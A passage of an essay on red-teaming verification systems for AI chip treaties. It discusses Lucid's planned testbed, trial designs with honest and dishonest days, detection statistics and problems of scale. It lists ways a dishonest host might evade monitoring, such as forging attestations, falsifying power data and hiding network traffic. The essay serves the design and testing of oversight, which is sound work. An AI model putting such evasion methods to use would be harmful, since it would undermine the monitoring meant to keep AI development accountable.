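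Even a flawless version would prove only where particular replies came from. A host could serve the approved model on some of its chips, supply valid proofs for every reply, and train a forbidden model on the remaining chips. To rule that out, the inspector must also account for what those other chips are doing.

### Lucid's planned testbed

Lucid has announced a testbed that would combine several verification methods, and it plans to pay people to attack them. The testbed consists of two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded European research institute whose computers will keep doing their normal work. The project is to last 18 months. Amodo has described the testbed as already operating, but Lucid's post describes plans and gives no results.

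| Claim to verify | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Where the chips are | A separate circuit board starts before the server, checks its built-in software and establishes its identity, and auditors check the location |
| How the host uses them | Software compares a signed list of declared jobs with measurements of power and network traffic |
| Which model they are running | The main and graphics processors supply attestations |

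The institute will write the attack plan, and Lucid will not see it in advance. Planned attacks include replacing built-in software, forging attestations, falsifying power data, hiding network traffic, overloading the system and tampering with the hardware. Before testing begins, the parties are to agree on rules for publishing the results.

These arrangements would avoid several problems in earlier exercises. The builder could not choose easy attacks, the defenders would not know what was coming, and nobody could withhold an embarrassing result. Because the institute runs the building, its staff can also act as a dishonest host would. The third claim is worth attacking early because it depends on attestations of the kind researchers forged in 2025.

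The acceptance targets are weaker than the arrangements. Lucid wants its estimates of computing from power use to be within 10% of H100 benchmarks. That would be useful, but in a data center with 100,000 chips, a 10% error equals the output of 10,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites with as few as 5,000 chips, because several of them could share a training run. Random errors would partly cancel over time, but a cheating host would try to push all the errors in the same direction, and accuracy on a benchmark does not show how well the estimate would withstand this.

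Lucid also aims to detect chips that move without permission and network traffic above an agreed limit, but its announcement gives no required detection rate or maximum rate of false alarms. Another target is to fix every high-severity or critical flaw the red team finds. A lazy red team would make this target easy to meet because it would find few flaws. Lucid could correct for this by planting flaws and reporting how many the red team found.

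### A test with real violations

AI verification is easier to red-team than nuclear verification because organizers can safely commit the actual violation. A team can train a real model on a few servers while claiming only to serve one. It can use publicly downloadable models, so the test need not expose secrets. Once the equipment is in place, another attempt costs little more than electricity and staff time. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of a workshop with about 40 participants, says that small demonstrations using ordinary components can come close to what a treaty would need.

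A test of Lucid's system, or one like it, could follow the design of Field Test 34. Suppose it has 40 one-day periods, 20 honest and 20 dishonest, assigned at random. Only the host's team and the organizers know which are which. On honest days the team does the work it declares. On dishonest days it trains a model while declaring inference, serves a model other than the approved one, or moves some of the chips. After each period, the inspectors decide whether the host complied, using only the evidence that an agreement would give them.

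The honest days should include the failed parts, software updates and sudden surges in demand that real data centers have, because these are likely to cause many of the false alarms. Cankaya notes that a hash check can fail because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory, and that the failure alone does not show which.

Unlike the players in the test-ban exercises, the host's team should devise its own deceptions. Months before the test, it should receive identical servers and monitoring equipment to take apart and practice on. Physical attacks must be allowed. If the agreement would provide cameras or joint guards, the test should include them, so that the team has to get past them to reach the monitored servers. Without them, a successful attack might show only that unguarded equipment is easy to tamper with.

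Organizers could raise the budget in stages, so that cheap attacks expose the obvious flaws before anyone pays for expensive ones:

| Round | Host's team | Access | What failure to defeat the system would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two people for a month | Software only | The system has no flaws that competent attackers find quickly |
| 2 | Five people for six months, with $10,000 of equipment | Software and hardware | It resists attacks on the scale of those that defeated server processors in 2025 |
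| 3 | Fifty people for a year, with a chip laboratory and AI agents | Software, hardware and supply chain | It might resist a modest state programme |

The third round would take 600 person-months. At $200,000 per person per year, salaries alone would cost $10 million, a large part of what Milton thinks the whole field has spent. In the effort model, 600 person-months without finding a flaw would reduce an 80% suspicion that one exists to about 1%, even if the flaw was one of the harder ones to find. The 1% figure depends on a guessed discovery rate, and a state could still spend far more. Milton also thinks that red-teaming this equipment needs state-level experience of attack and defense, which few private teams have.

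The organizers should be independent of the builder. Before the first day, they could deposit the rules, a forecast and the random draw with an outside party. For an agreement between the United States and China, each country could provide a host's team to attack its own copy of the same published design, though export controls might prevent the two teams from using the same chips. There may also be nobody in China to ask yet, since workshop participants found that researchers working on AI treaty verification there were "essentially nonexistent".

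### What forty days could show

Suppose the inspectors catch 18 of the 20 violations and raise no false alarms on the 20 honest days. The detection rate in the test is 90%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. By the calculation behind the rule of three, zero false alarms in 20 days is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. At that rate, an inspector who reached a verdict every week would falsely accuse an honest host about seven times a year at a single site.

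False alarms matter even more when violations are rare. If a host cheats in one week out of 100, only about 6% of alarms would be genuine at a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. Governments would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and a cheater could rely on that. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, nearly half of the alarms would be genuine.

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 1%, the inspectors would need about 300 honest periods without a false alarm, or ten months of daily trials. Hourly trials would take less than two weeks, but an hour provides less evidence than a day, and one faulty sensor could affect many consecutive hours. The organizers would do better to run several servers in parallel and vary the work, although servers of the same design can share a fault.

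The two missed violations need closer study than the overall rate. Suppose the host's team used four methods five times each, and both misses involved the same method. It escaped detection in two of five attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. A real host would drop the other three methods and use this one every time. The organizers should repeat any method that succeeds, perhaps 20 more times, to learn whether it works reliably or the host's team was lucky.

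Repeated attempts also show how long a host could keep cheating. If each week of forbidden training had an independent 40% chance of escaping notice, an eight-week run would go unnoticed less than once in 1,000 attempts. But if the team failed three times because it was still perfecting its method, then succeeded twice because it had fixed the problem, the same method might hide all eight weeks. The organizers should publish the order of the results, which would help to distinguish these cases.

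A better test would also include violations of several sizes and report a detection rate for each. Training on all 16 chips should be much easier to notice than training on one of them while the other 15 do honest work. If every dishonest day used all the chips, inspectors might score 20 out of 20 and still miss a host that diverted a small share of a large data center. Before the test, the parties would have to agree on the smallest violation that matters to them, which is a political decision.

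### Undeclared chips and larger clusters

A test on 16 chips can't show that a system would work on 100,000. Lucid's testbed has two servers, which engineers can check by hand. At eight chips per server, a data center with 100,000 chips would have 12,500 servers. If installers wired one server in 1,000 incorrectly, about 100 chips would go unmonitored. Even if each server caused only one false alarm every ten years, inspectors would have to investigate more than three a day. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has solved the problem of scale, and considers the hardest parts to be the number of monitoring devices and making sure they are installed correctly.

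A large training run also differs from a small one because thousands of chips continually exchange results. Two servers cannot reproduce that traffic or all the ways to hide data in it. Tests on a few hundred chips could close some of the gap, and separate teams could check a random sample of installations in a working data center.

Equipment attached to declared servers cannot detect undeclared ones, so a state could pass every test in its official data centers and train the forbidden model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onward to prevent this, since they expect secret data centers to be hard to find. They also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes. Red teams could test the tracking separately by trying to remove marked chips from an inventory without the inspectors noticing, but that would not reveal chips that a state had hidden before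 the inventory began.
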